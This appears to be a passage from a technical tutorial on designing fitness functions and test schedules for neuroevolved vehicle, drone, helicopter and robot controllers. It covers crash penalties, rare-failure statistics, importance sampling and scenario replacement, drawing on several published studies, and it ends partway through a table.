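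**Stochastic ranking** sometimes lets a useful but unsafe candidate outrank a safer one. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, sort the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. If both neighbours are safe, the method compares them on task reward. If at least one is unsafe, it compares them on task reward with a fixed probability, and on violation otherwise.

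If that probability is 45%, the bold candidate with one crash beats the careful one in 45% of their direct comparisons, so it can keep producing offspring, some of which may inherit its speed without its crash. The probability replaces the penalty, but its scale is easier to understand because the method follows Deb's rules at 0 and ignores safety at 1.

Runarsson and Yao found that stochastic ranking alone significantly improved the search on 13 benchmark problems. A designer who uses it for a controller should still choose the final candidate by a fixed rule, because a random ranking can put a dangerous candidate first.

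Treating safety and performance as **separate objectives** postpones the trade-off between them. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. In the table of four candidates, the careful one dominates the clumsy one, and also the parked one, because it performs better with the same number of crashes. Neither the bold nor the careful candidate dominates the other, so the program keeps both and the designer chooses between them at the end.

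Dominance removes an idle candidate as soon as an equally safe one does more work. A penalty may not remove it if no such candidate has appeared yet. Until one appears, the idle candidate survives under dominance alongside the others but doesn't outrank them. The disadvantage of dominance is that the program may spend much of its time improving candidates that are too dangerous to use. Coello Coello and Mezura Montes build dominance into the tournaments of a genetic algorithm in *Constraint-handling in genetic algorithms through the use of dominance-based tournament selection*. Their method needs no penalty function and no special technique for keeping the population varied.

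### Survival as the only goal

Eraqi and colleagues scored cars only on survival time, so they did not have to choose a penalty. This score can rank the cars even when the whole first generation crashes, because a car that lasts 60 steps scores higher than one that lasts 40.

On a walled track this worked well. The cars couldn't stop and had to steer round the corners to survive, and they learned to navigate in fewer than 50 generations. The first difficult corner took 12 generations, after which fitness rose sharply because the same skill worked on later corners. A 180-degree turn on a narrow track was harder, because changes that helped with it made the car fail at the earlier corner. On a wider track, the car learned both and drove for hours without a collision.

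The spinning described earlier appeared in an open rectangle with other moving vehicles, where a car could survive without going anywhere.

When several vehicles were moving, the simulator also had to determine which one had caused a collision. It held a vehicle responsible if the crash would still had happened had only that vehicle moved during the last time step. This rule is easy to compute, but it can leave a collision with no responsible vehicle. If two cars are 1.5 metres apart and each moves 1 metre towards the other, they collide, although neither would have reached the other by moving alone. The rule also ignores everything before the last step, so a car that cuts in front of another and is then hit from behind may escape blame. Gran Turismo Sophy's developers found similar gaps in their own rules.

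Eraqi and colleagues gave spinning cars zero fitness, so a spinning car now ranked below one that crashed after a single step. Because tournament selection depends only on rank, any large penalty would have had the same effect.

This patch worked, but it depends on a definition of spinning. A car that drives in slightly wider circles might not meet that definition and would then receive full credit for surviving. If nearly every candidate spins, those that do all score zero, and selection can't favour the ones that spin least.

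A reward for progress, such as a point for each new 5-metre square the car enters, would deal with both spinning and wide circles. A car that circles with a radius of 2 metres can enter at most four squares, however long it survives, while one that covers a 50-by-50-metre arena can enter 100. Cars that drift a little would rank above cars that spin in place, so selection could improve them gradually. Distance driven would not work as the measure of progress, because at a fixed speed a spinning car covers as much distance as any other.

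If the fitness function rewarded progress, the designer would have to decide how much survival to give up for it. The patch avoids that decision. It was a reasonable shortcut for demonstrating collision avoidance with no destination, but rewarding progress is the better choice for a vehicle with a task to perform. Eraqi and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

They did test what happened when every vehicle used the winning controller, which had evolved among vehicles that drove at random. Collisions per second fell by 76%, 77%, 52% and 9% in the four traffic patterns. When each vehicle instead continued to evolve its own controller from the trained population, collisions fell by about 90% on average. (A later section covers their training on successive traffic patterns.)

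### Penalties that depend on the time left

A crash penalty can also grow with the time remaining in the run. The Reinforcement Learning Competitions of 2008 and 2009 used such a penalty in an event where a simulated helicopter had to hover near a fixed point for ten minutes in an unknown wind. The helicopter lost points for every deviation. A crash ended the flight and deducted the most points the helicopter could have lost in the remaining time, so crashing could never save points.

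The team that won in 2008 evolved neural networks and used the total reward from one flight as fitness. The organisers had supplied a simple controller that hovered badly but never crashed. Starting from this controller made evolution much faster and avoided a first generation in which every controller was unsafe.

Evolving a good controller still took tens of thousands of flights, too many for an event in which every flight counted. The team therefore evolved ten controllers beforehand, each for a different wind. In each test, it tried all ten and used the best for the remaining 990 flights. A rival team evolved its controllers during the event, making only small changes to the safe one. It kept pace for about a third of the event but crashed three times and finished fourth.

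The winds were more variable in 2009. In practice runs, the method from 2008 lost an average of 216 points per flight when it didn't crash. An alternative method, which evolved controllers in a learned model of the helicopter, lost 448 points per flight but never crashed in 80 runs. A crash at the start of a flight loses about 10 million points, so one such crash in about 43,000 flights would cancel the 2008 method's advantage of 232 points per flight. That is one crash in every 43 runs of 1,000 flights, and the 2008 method crashed in roughly one run in ten.

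The team combined the two methods and added a safeguard that switched to a fallback controller when the helicopter seemed to be in danger. This entry did best in 19 of the 20 test runs, but in the twentieth it crashed and fell to second place. The winning entry had lost 85% more points than this one over the first 19 runs. The safeguard had detected the danger, but the fallback controller couldn't recover. The team had evolved the fallback controller to hover well in still air, so its fitness had never depended on recovering from a dangerous position. With the organisers' crude controller as the fallback, the helicopter didn't crash in 300 further runs.

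*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Gavra and van Kampen, 2024) uses a similar penalty for a controller that keeps a simulated Cessna Citation II at the required pitch and roll. At each time step, the controller loses at most 1 point for flying inaccurately. If it crashes, it loses 20 points for every step left in the 20-second flight. The penalty for crashing with a quarter of the flight left is therefore five times the most a controller can lose for inaccuracy over a whole flight. Later crashes lose fewer points, so selection favours candidates that stay in the air longer even when an entire generation crashes.

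Their method also takes account of safety when it creates new candidates:

1. The program records the moments when a candidate's angle of attack goes above 11 degrees or its roll above 60.
2. It calculates how strongly each weight in the network affects the controls at those moments.
3. It makes smaller random changes to the weights with the strongest effect.

The offspring are therefore less likely to behave very differently from their parent when the aircraft is close to a stall or an unstable spiral. Gavra and van Kampen stress that this discourages unsafe behaviour but does not prevent it. With ten candidates, this mutation led to significantly higher final rewards than two other kinds. They don't report separate crash counts for the three kinds.

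The program also trains one controller by reinforcement learning and copies it into the population each generation, in place of the least fit candidate. With 50 candidates, the best controller followed the required angles more accurately than one trained only by reinforcement learning in nine of ten tests, which included iced wings and damaged controls. Its error was 45% lower with a restricted aileron but about 6% higher with a jammed rudder.

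The larger population trained on five million steps and the reinforcement-learning controller on one million, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison also provides little evidence about the crash penalty, because both methods used it and none of the trained controllers ended a flight early.

### Paying a rover to explore

A fitness function can score only the final result or describe the desired behaviour in detail. *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) compared four classes of fitness function that require different amounts of prior knowledge. It used NEAT to evolve simulated robots for tasks such as avoiding obstacles and returning to a goal, then compared how quickly the controllers converged, how well they adapted, and how they scored on one another's fitness functions. Building in more knowledge could make a task easier,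 so a controller evolved with a detailed fitness function may do better than one scored only on survival even if the evolutionary method is no better.

Shrestha and Bhattarai (2025), in *NEAT-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments*, built in a great deal of knowledge. They evolved populations of 100 controllers to search a building, find survivors outdoors and inspect an industrial site. The main terms of their fitness function were:

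| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Visiting a required room or finding a survivor | +1,000 |
| Reaching an inspection point | +500 |
| Entering a new 5-metre square | +10 |
| Each second | −1 |
| Each metre travelled | −0.5 |
| Collision | −500 |
| Entering a fire or toxic area | −300 |
| Moving less than half a metre in 5 seconds without reaching a goal | −100, and the run ends |

The last term is a stagnation penalty, intended to remove rovers that sit still, but at these values it reduces the number of points they lose. A rover that never moves loses 105 points because the run ends after 5 seconds, whereas without the penalty it would lose 300 over a five-minute run. The rule does save computing time, because the simulator spends 5 seconds on an idle rover instead of 300.

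The reward for new squares gives the rover a better incentive to move. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, the rover loses 7.5 points crossing a new square and earns 10, a small net gain. Below about 0.67 metres per second, it loses points overall by exploring, but exploring at either speed is still better than repeatedly crossing old ground. Driving in circles 2 metres wide would not trigger the stagnation rule, but it would earn almost nothing.

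Shrestha and Bhattarai report that, before they added the exploration reward, many controllers learned only to avoid crashing and did not seek goals. In the outdoor search, removing this reward cut the share of successful missions from 78% to about 50%. When they set the reward too high, a rover passed near survivors without stopping. They did not test the stagnation penalty separately, so their results support rewarding progress more than penalising stagnation.

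They compared the evolved controllers with ones trained by reinforcement learning and with simple hand-written strategies. Each cell gives the share of successful missions, followed by the average number of collisions:

| Task | Evolved | Reinforcement learning | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a building | 92%, 0.4 | 90%, 0.6 | 60%, 0.2 |
| Finding survivors | 78%, 1.5 | 72%, 2.0 | 50%, 0.5 |
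| Inspecting a site | 55%, 0.2 | 50%, 0.3 | 30%, 0.1 |

The first comparison used 50 trials, so the difference between 92% and 90% is one mission. The researchers also adjusted the evolution by hand when it stalled. Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The average reward of 4,600 for inspections is well above the 2,500 available for reaching all five inspection points, and exploration could add only a few hundred more.

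The hand-written strategies had the fewest collisions in every task but completed the fewest missions. The fitness function rewards finding a survivor twice as much as it penalises a collision, so a rover that hits something once on the way to each survivor still gains fitness. Shrestha and Bhattarai suggest that treating success and collisions as separate objectives could produce a range of controllers, from very safe and slow to faster and riskier. A rescue team could then decide how many collisions to accept for each additional survivor found.

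## How many scenarios it takes to see a rare failure

A penalty affects a controller's score only if the controller fails while the program is scoring it. The careful delivery vehicle collides in one run in 200, so a test of 50 runs will usually contain no collision. The vehicle's score is then the same whether the penalty is 10 points or 10 million.

A short test can also miss the faults of a much worse controller. The fast vehicle collides in 5% of its runs, but it has about a 60% chance of completing ten scenarios without a collision. When it does, and each vehicle earns its average task reward, the fast one scores 10 and the careful one scores 8, however large the collision penalty is.

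### The chance of seeing nothing

If a controller fails with probability p in each scenario, it gets through one scenario safely with probability 1 − p. If the scenarios are independent, it gets through n of them with probability

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

This is the chance that a test of n scenarios reveals no failure at all:

| True failure rate | 10 scenarios | 50 scenarios | 200 scenarios | 1,000 scenarios |
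|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about **3/n**, which statisticians call the rule of three. A controller with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials. For 50 runs without a failure, the exact limit is 5.8% and the rule of three gives 6%.

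A designer needs about 3,000 runs without a crash to support a claim of at most one crash in 1,000 trips, and about 300,000 to support a claim of at most one in 100,000.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, which *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues) demonstrated it by training the traffic around a simulated car to make the car crash. The program earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because hardly any of its data came from moments when a crash was possible. When the researchers kept only the data from those critical moments, discarding 99.3% of the time steps, the same algorithm learned to cause crashes. The experiment rewarded crashes, but a penalty for an equally rare event would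 be just as hard to learn from.

Near misses provide evidence about safety more often than crashes do. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports a thousand near misses for every crash in simulated testing. At that ratio, a car that crashes once in 100,000 runs has a near miss about once in 100. It also reports that training on both crashes and near misses improved safety by 90%, but it doesn't give the crash rates behind that figure.

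### Fifty encounters between two drones

The AGENT study by Behjat, Chidambaran and Chowdhury shows what a clean training record can hide. When two drones are on a collision course, the evolved network decides how long to wait and how far to turn, and both drones turn the same way. The researchers count any approach closer than 1.5 metres as a collision. The fitness of a network over its training scenarios is

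**F = 1 − [E_B × Σ(shortfall)² + E] / (2 × E_B)**

E is the energy both drones use for the manoeuvre, and E_B is the battery capacity. The shortfall is how many metres the closest approach falls below 1.5, or zero if the drones stay further apart. If a manoeuvre would use more energy than the battery holds, the formula treats the closest approach as zero.

Dividing the formula by 2E_B makes the safety and energy penalties easier to compare. A direct hit subtracts ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, more than twice as much as draining the whole battery. A pass at 1.4 metres subtracts only 0.005, the same as using 1% of the battery.

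Behjat and colleagues used a population of 400 networks and allowed 60 generations. The network they chose avoided a collision in all 50 training scenarios. They then tested it on 200 new scenarios from the same distribution, and it avoided a collision in 192, a failure rate of 4%. (With only eight failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.)

A slower program that planned each of the 200 encounters separately still failed in four of them. Some of the network's eight failures may therefore have been in encounters that no change of heading could have solved.

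The fitness formula may also have contributed. Among networks that clear all 50 scenarios, every shortfall is zero, so fitness differs only by energy use. A wider turn presumably uses more energy, so selection would favour networks that pass just outside 1.5 metres. Such a network could come inside the limit in a slightly harder encounter.

### Lucky candidates

Chance alone could also explain the gap between 50 out of 50 and 192 out of 200. A controller that fails 4% of the time passes 50 independent scenarios with probability 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. If all 400 networks in a generation failed 4% of the time, about 52 would pass all 50. Even if they all failed 10% of the time, about two would.

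The program picks the network with the best record, so it tends to pick a lucky one. This weakens the rule of three, which assumes that the designer chose the controller before seeing the results. For a single controller, 50 clean runs put the 95% limit at about 6%. For the best of 400, the calculation has to allow for any of them being the lucky one:

400 × (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

This gives a limit of about 16%. Evolution makes the problem worse because each generation descends from networks that did well on the same 50 encounters. Over 60 generations the program may try as many as 24,000 networks, and later ones can adapt to quirks of those encounters.

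More training scenarios make it less likely that a controller will pass by luck, but the simplest safeguard is to test the chosen controller on scenarios not used to choose it, as Behjat and colleagues did. If the designer tests ten finalists on the new scenarios and keeps the best, its result is again somewhat too optimistic.

The same bias appears when researchers report the best of several training rounds. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, a study of robots that retrain on their own failures, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that their best-round scores may be optimistic because they used the test results to pick the rounds.

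### Telling two controllers apart

A test can contain several failures and still rank two controllers wrongly. With a penalty of 100, the careful delivery vehicle has a true score of 7.5 and the fast one 5, a difference of 2.5 points. Suppose that collisions are the only source of variation, so each vehicle earns the same task reward in every run. The penalty in a single run is then either 0 or 100, and its variance is

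C² × p × (1 − p)

This comes to 475 for the fast vehicle and about 50 for the careful one. If each vehicle runs in its own n independent scenarios, the standard error of the measured difference, which is its typical random error, is √(525/n). For the true difference to be two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, n has to be

4 × 525 / 2.5² = 336

Each vehicle therefore needs about 340 scenarios. With only 50, the fast vehicle scores higher in about 13% of comparisons and ties in another 21%.

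A larger penalty helps only up to a point. At C = 1,000 the true difference grows to 43 points, and about 114 scenarios are enough. But the noise grows in proportion to the penalty, so no penalty can bring the number below about 104. Rarer failures need more scenarios. Distinguishing a collision rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1% takes about 1,500 scenarios per controller, however large the penalty.

### Giving every candidate the same scenarios

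A designer can reduce the noise by running all the candidates on the same scenarios. An unusually narrow street in one scenario then lowers every candidate's score, so much of its effect cancels when the program compares the scores.

The saving is largest when the candidates are similar, as a parent and its offspring often are. Suppose a parent fails in 5% of scenarios and its offspring in 4%, and the offspring fails only where the parent does. Distinguishing their failure rates by two standard errors takes about 3,400 runs of each on separate scenarios. On shared scenarios it takes about 400, because only the 1% of scenarios where their outcomes differ affect the comparison. The saving is smaller for the fast and careful vehicles. Sharing scenarios reduces the runs needed from about 340 of each to 275 at best, because the careful vehicle has so few collisions that the fast one could share.

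He and colleagues tested two versions of a robot-arm controller on the same 1,000 simulated episodes. The new version succeeded in 19 episodes where the old one had failed, and failed in 8 where the old one had succeeded, so the failure rate fell from 14.4% to 13.3%. The net gain of 11 episodes is about 2.1 standard errors. If each version had been tested on its own set of 1,000 episodes, the same failure rates would have differed by only about 0.7 standard errors, which is no evidence of an improvement.

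Sharing scenarios makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make the scenarios more representative. If the set never changes, the candidates can still adapt to it. (The next section covers experiments that vary the number of scenarios and how often the program replaces them.)

### Average, worst case and tail

An average can hide a few terrible runs, so a designer may prefer to score a controller only by its worst run, or by the mean of its worst few percent of runs, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

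Suppose that two vehicles each deliver ten parcels in every one of 100 runs. The first has one serious crash, which costs 100 points. The second has five minor bumps in separate runs, at 30 points each. The higher score in each column is in bold:

| Vehicle | Average | Worst run | Mean of worst 2% | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crash | **9** | −90 | −40 | **−10** |
| Five bumps | 8.5 | **−20** | **−20** | −20 |

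The vehicle that crashed scores better on average, but the one that had only bumps scores better on its worst run. Either can have the better tail score, depending on how much of the tail the score includes.

A worst-case score works best when a small set of scenarios can cover everything that might happen. *Training Detection-Range-Frugal Cooperative Collision Avoidance Models for Quadcopters via Neuroevolution* (Behjat, Gabani and Chowdhury, 2019), a later drone study, uses one. Two identical drones fly towards each other at the same height, so the angle between their paths defines the encounter. For each of 36 angles, from 5 to 180 degrees, the program finds the shortest distance at which the drones can detect each other and still avoid a collision. The network's score is the largest of these 36 distances, which evolution minimises.

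The finished network avoided a collision at all 180 whole-number angles, 144 of which were new to it. These results are stronger evidence about the untested angles than successes at 180 random angles would be, because a failure could only go unseen in the one-degree gaps between tests. The test doesn't cover drones with different speeds or at different heights.

A worst-case score over randomly chosen scenarios gets lower as the test gets longer. In 1,000 runs, the careful delivery vehicle has a 99.3% chance of at least one collision. The fast vehicle is almost certain to have one too, so the score depends only on how bad each vehicle's worst collision was, not how many it had. A single scenario that no controller could survive has a similar effect.

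The tail score avoids some of this, but if only one kind of accident is possible, it may only raise the penalty. Suppose again that the careful vehicle delivers eight parcels in every run and the penalty for a collision is 100. A tenth of its worst 5% of runs are collisions, so its tail score is 8 − 10 = −2. The fast vehicle's worst 5% are all collisions, so it scores −90, and the parked vehicle scores 0. The vehicles had the same scores earlier with a penalty of 2,000. As long as accidents happen in at most 5% of runs, scoring the worst 5% has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 20, and here the parked vehicle scores highest as a result.

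The tail score is therefore more useful when accidents differ in severity, but it needs more data because it ignores most of the runs. A test of 50 scenarios has only two or three runs in the worst 5%, and getting 20 such runs takes 400 scenarios.

### Looking for trouble on purpose

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. In a study by He and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot failed about once in 2,800 runs, so seeing 100 failures would have taken about 280,000 random runs. Testers usually choose dangerous scenarios deliberately instead.

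*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which by the rule of three puts the collision rate under those conditions below about 0.15%. The researchers then trained two programs to choose harmful errors, using 1,000 runs for each. In 300 further runs, one program caused a collision 94.6% of the time. The other caused only nine collisions, but with errors much more likely to occur by chance. Braking could not have prevented four of those nine, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

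Neither program's collision rate says how often the truck would crash in normal use, because the programs picked the errors. To recover the true rate, the designer has to give each run a weight:

**weight = how often the scenario occurs naturally / how often the test used it**

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate by adding the weights of the failed runs and dividing by the total number of runs. If a test uses a scenario 25 times as often as it occurs in reality, each failure in that scenario has a weight of 1/25, so the estimate is still correct on average.

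Suppose all of the careful vehicle's collisions happen at blind corners, which make up 2% of scenarios, and that it collides at a quarter of them. Its overall collision rate is then 0.5%, as before. In 1,000 random runs, it meets about 20 blind corners and has about 5 collisions. If the designer instead makes half of the scenarios blind corners, it has about 125 collisions. Each collision is given a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 to correct for the extra blind corners, so the estimated rate is 125 × 0.04 / 1,000, again 0.5%. This estimate is as precise as one from about 28,000 random runs.

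The method depends on a good guess about which scenarios are dangerous. An ordinary scenario in this test has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, so one unexpected collision on an open road would count as much as 49 at blind corners. If the designer had left out open roads, the estimate would miss those collisions. He and colleagues therefore gave every scenario at least a small chance of selection.

Feng and colleagues used weighting on a much larger scale. Their trained traffic behaves normally most of the time but makes a dangerous move at selected moments. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in about one run in 310 with the trained traffic, compared with one in 6.3 million with natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the test. Reaching the same precision took 190 million runs with natural traffic and about 91,000 with the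 trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer.

A test that produces more crashes doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of the true crash rate. When Feng and colleagues trained the traffic differently, crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated it.

In the more recent work by He and colleagues, a network predicted which bumps and dips in the ground were likely to make the four-legged robot fail, and the researchers tested on those more often. From about 120,000 runs of each controller, they estimated that retraining and other changes had reduced failures from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000 runs. The original controller failed at least 681 times in the targeted runs, compared with the roughly 43 failures expected from the same number of random runs.

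They also tested a real robot arm in 50 weighted trials of putting a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%, but the weights were so unequal that the trials were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones (an effective sample size of 12.44). The 95% interval for the improved version runs from 1.3% to 6.6%. The same network guided both the robot's training and the choice of test scenarios, so if it fails to detect some kind of danger, both will contain few examples of it.

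The rule of three doesn't apply directly to weighted runs, since passing every test at blind corners is little evidence of safety on open roads. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives limits on the failure rate that account for the weights and hold for a finite number of runs.

A designer who trains on dangerous scenarios needs weights too if the score is meant to reflect normal use. When half of the scenarios are at blind corners, the careful vehicle collides in 12.5% of its runs. If it still delivers eight parcels per run and the penalty for a collision is 100, its unweighted score is −4.5, and the program would select a vehicle that stays parked instead.

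## Changing the number and choice of scenarios during training

A designer can test one finished controller in thousands of scenarios. During training, an evolutionary method must score a whole population in every generation, so it tests each candidate in far fewer. A scenario schedule sets how many scenarios the program uses for each candidate, how often it replaces them, and whether they become harder or more numerous. These three choices are separate. For example, a program could keep the same 200 scenarios throughout, draw 25 new ones in every generation, or start with one and add others as the controllers improve.

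### What a longer test costs

The number of simulator runs is the population size times the number of generations times the number of scenarios. With 50 million runs and a population of 100, evolution can continue for 20,000 generations if it uses 25 scenarios, but only 2,500 if it uses 200. Using 200 scenarios ranks the candidates more reliably but leaves an eighth as many generations to improve them.

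Replacing scenarios also requires extra runs. Many methods let a good parent survive alongside its offspring and reuse its old score, but the scores can be compared fairly only while the scenarios stay the same. After replacing them, the program has to run the parents again on the new ones. If each parent has one offspring, replacing the scenarios in every generation doubles the number of runs per generation, while replacing them every 100 generations adds only 1%.

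### Balancing poles under three schedules

*Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi, 2017) compares schedules using this budget and population. The controller pushes a cart along a 4.8-metre track to keep two hinged poles upright. The slope of the track, its friction and the starting positions and speeds vary between scenarios. Fitness is the share of 1,000 time steps that pass before a pole tips more than 36 degrees or the cart leaves the track.

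They tested the evolved controllers in 1,000 random scenarios. The table gives the average score out of 1,000, using the best mutation rate and selection noise found for each entry:

| Scenarios per candidate | Never replaced | Replaced every generation | Replaced every 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 130 | – |
| 15 | – | 682 | – |
| 25 | – | 710 | 760 |
| 50 | 646 | 699 | 745 |
| 100 | 658 | – | 719 |
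| 150 | 654 | – | 716 |
| 200 | 659 | 617 | 679 |
| 300 | 626 | – | – |

The best number was 200 when the scenarios stayed fixed, although 100 did practically as well. It was 25 under both replacement schedules. (With replacement every 100 generations, 25 was also the smallest number in the table, so an even shorter test might have done better.)

With each schedule at its best settings, replacing scenarios every 100 generations significantly outperformed both replacing them every generation and keeping them fixed. Replacement every generation outperformed fixed scenarios. The 100-generation schedule also performed best when every schedule ran for 5,000 generations regardless of the computation required, so the extra computation needed to re-run parents doesn't explain its advantage. It still performed best when Milano and colleagues doubled the budget to 100 million runs.

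In a separate comparison with 50 scenarios, replacing scenarios every 10, 25, 50, 100 or 200 generations gave results that did not differ significantly. All of these intervals did better than replacing scenarios every generation or at intervals of 500 generations or more.

Replacing some scenarios helps because a population can adapt to the quirks of a fixed set. Milano and colleagues suggest that constant replacement does worse than occasional replacement because a useful change needs time to spread and be refined before the conditions change again. They found that controllers' behaviour changed most from one generation to the next under the 100-generation schedule, and that faster change went with better performance (a correlation of about 0.5), though this doesn't show that the change caused the improvement. To check whether a few lucky sets of scenarios were responsible, they evolved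 copies of the same populations on 100 different sets. Early in evolution, the copies improved by similar amounts on all of them.

### Why rare collisions may need a different schedule

Almost every pole-balancing scenario helps rank the candidates, because even the best controllers averaged only 760 out of 1,000, and a controller that lasts 600 steps scores higher than one that lasts 500. A collision that happens once in 200 runs gives the program much less information for ranking them.

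The delivery vehicle's collisions all happen at blind corners, which make up 2% of scenarios. A random set of 25 scenarios has a 60% chance of containing no blind corner. If the program keeps such a set for 100 generations, slowing down at corners does not improve fitness during that time, and the population could lose that behaviour. If the program draws a new set every generation, about 40% of generations include a blind corner. With 200 scenarios per set, only about 2% of sets lack one.

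Rare dangers therefore favour more scenarios or faster replacement than the balancing results suggest. A cheaper option is to put one blind corner in every set of 25. Corners then make up 4% of the set instead of 2%, so the program should give that scenario about half the usual weight. (Milano and colleagues tested nothing of this kind, so the argument rests on arithmetic alone.)

### Different evolutionary methods, different intervals

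Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, repeated the comparison with five methods on a similar balancing task. SSS is a simple method like the one Milano and colleagues used, in which each parent has one mutated offspring and the best half of the combined group survives. CMA-ES, xNES and sNES instead keep a probability distribution over the network's weights and move it towards the samples that score well. NEAT is the method that grows its networks. Each candidate faced 20 scenarios, and the table gives the average share of a run for which the best controller kept the poles up:

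| Method | Never replaced | Every 100 generations | Every 25 | Every 10 | Every generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| CMA-ES | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| xNES | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| sNES | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| NEAT | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Replacing scenarios during training helped every method except NEAT, but only SSS and CMA-ES did best at intermediate intervals. sNES clearly did best with new scenarios in every generation, and xNES did at least as well with them as with any other schedule. Pagliuca and Nolfi note that a method that estimates the best direction over many generations also averages over the scenarios in those generations. That might explain why xNES and sNES cope with constant change, but CMA-ES works in a similar way and did not cope with it.

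Pagliuca and Nolfi also varied the number of scenarios from 1 to 1,000, replacing the scenarios in every generation. For xNES, the score rose from 0.09 with one scenario to 0.61 with 50, then fell to 0.52 with 1,000. They conclude that about 50 scenarios are enough for any of the methods, but this doesn't fit their figures for SSS, which scored 0.21 with 10 scenarios and 0.12 with 50.

When scenarios change during training, the candidate with the highest fitness of the whole run may simply have been tested on an easy set. Pagliuca and Nolfi therefore tested the best candidate of each generation on the same 500 separate validation scenarios and kept the one that scored highest. In a fair number of runs, that candidate came from the middle or even the beginning of evolution, so testing only the last generation would have missed it. Their reported scores come from the same validation scenarios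 they used to choose the candidate, so the scores are biased slightly upward.

They also evolved a racing car, whose fitness was the distance it covered, reduced if it left the track or spun. It used only three scenarios per candidate, replaced every 20 generations. The best evolved car covered 5,078 metres in about 200 seconds, compared with 4,659 for the best hand-written driver. But the track had no other cars, and they did not compare schedules on this task. (As printed, the penalty for leaving the track is so steep that under two seconds off it cancels the whole score. If the formula was meant to square the share of time spent off the track, a car that never touched it would lose only a quarter.)

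### Estimating performance on scenarios a candidate never ran

A program can also use a large set of scenarios without running every candidate in all of them. Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011), in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, call their version ProGAb. In each generation,

1. all 200 candidates run in a single training scenario;
2. one candidate that behaves unlike those tested before also runs in the whole validation set;
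3. every other candidate gets an estimated validation score, which is an average of the scores measured so far, with most weight on controllers that behaved similarly in the training scenario;
4. selection favours a high training score, a high estimated score and unusual behaviour.

With 180 validation scenarios, a generation takes 380 runs. Running all the candidates in all the scenarios would take 36,000.

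The first test was a T-shaped maze in which a robot sees two letters and has to turn left for one particular pair and right for any other. The size of the maze and the robot's starting position and heading varied. Pinville and colleagues gave five methods the same budget of about 3.8 million runs and repeated each 20 times. They counted a repetition as successful if its best controller coped with at least 150 of the 180 validation scenarios:

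| Scenarios for each candidate | Generations | Successful repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| One, never replaced | 19,000 | 0 of 20 |
| Ten, never replaced | 1,900 | 6 |
| Ten, replaced every generation | 1,900 | 12 |
| All 180 | 110 | 1 |
| ProGAb | 10,000 | 14 |

Controllers trained on one scenario learned too little, and using 180 scenarios left too few generations for training. Replacing the ten scenarios during training gave an advantage, but it was not statistically significant in the final scores.

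In a harder task, the robot had to carry up to four balls to a basket. With four scenarios replaced in every generation, it collected a median of 2.13 balls on the validation set but only 0.74 on a test set with a larger arena and new starting points. The training scenarios came from the 30 in the validation set, so a good validation score was little evidence of general skill. ProGAb's median fell less, from 2.63 to 2.23.

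ProGAb's estimate would be less reliable for rare accidents. Two vehicles that behave alike on one ordinary street would get similar estimated scores, even if only one slows down for blind corners.

### Adding one traffic pattern at a time

The car that Eraqi and colleagues evolved in their first traffic pattern did badly in the other three, and so did the cars they evolved in each of the others. The full results, in time steps before the first collision, are:

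| Trained on | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 2,115 | 544 | 558 | 432 |
| Pattern 2 | 595 | 2,305 | 136 | 931 |
| Pattern 3 | 159 | 351 | 3,050 | 460 |
| Pattern 4 | 559 | 334 | 1,080 | 2,560 |

On average, a car survived about 2,500 steps in the traffic it was trained in and 510 in unfamiliar traffic. The car with the highest score, 3,050, had the lowest average in unfamiliar traffic.

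Eraqi and colleagues then trained a car on the patterns in turn. When its fitness passed 80% of a preset threshold, they added another pattern and averaged the fitness over all the patterns so far:

| Stage | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern | 1,936 | – | – | 1,936 |
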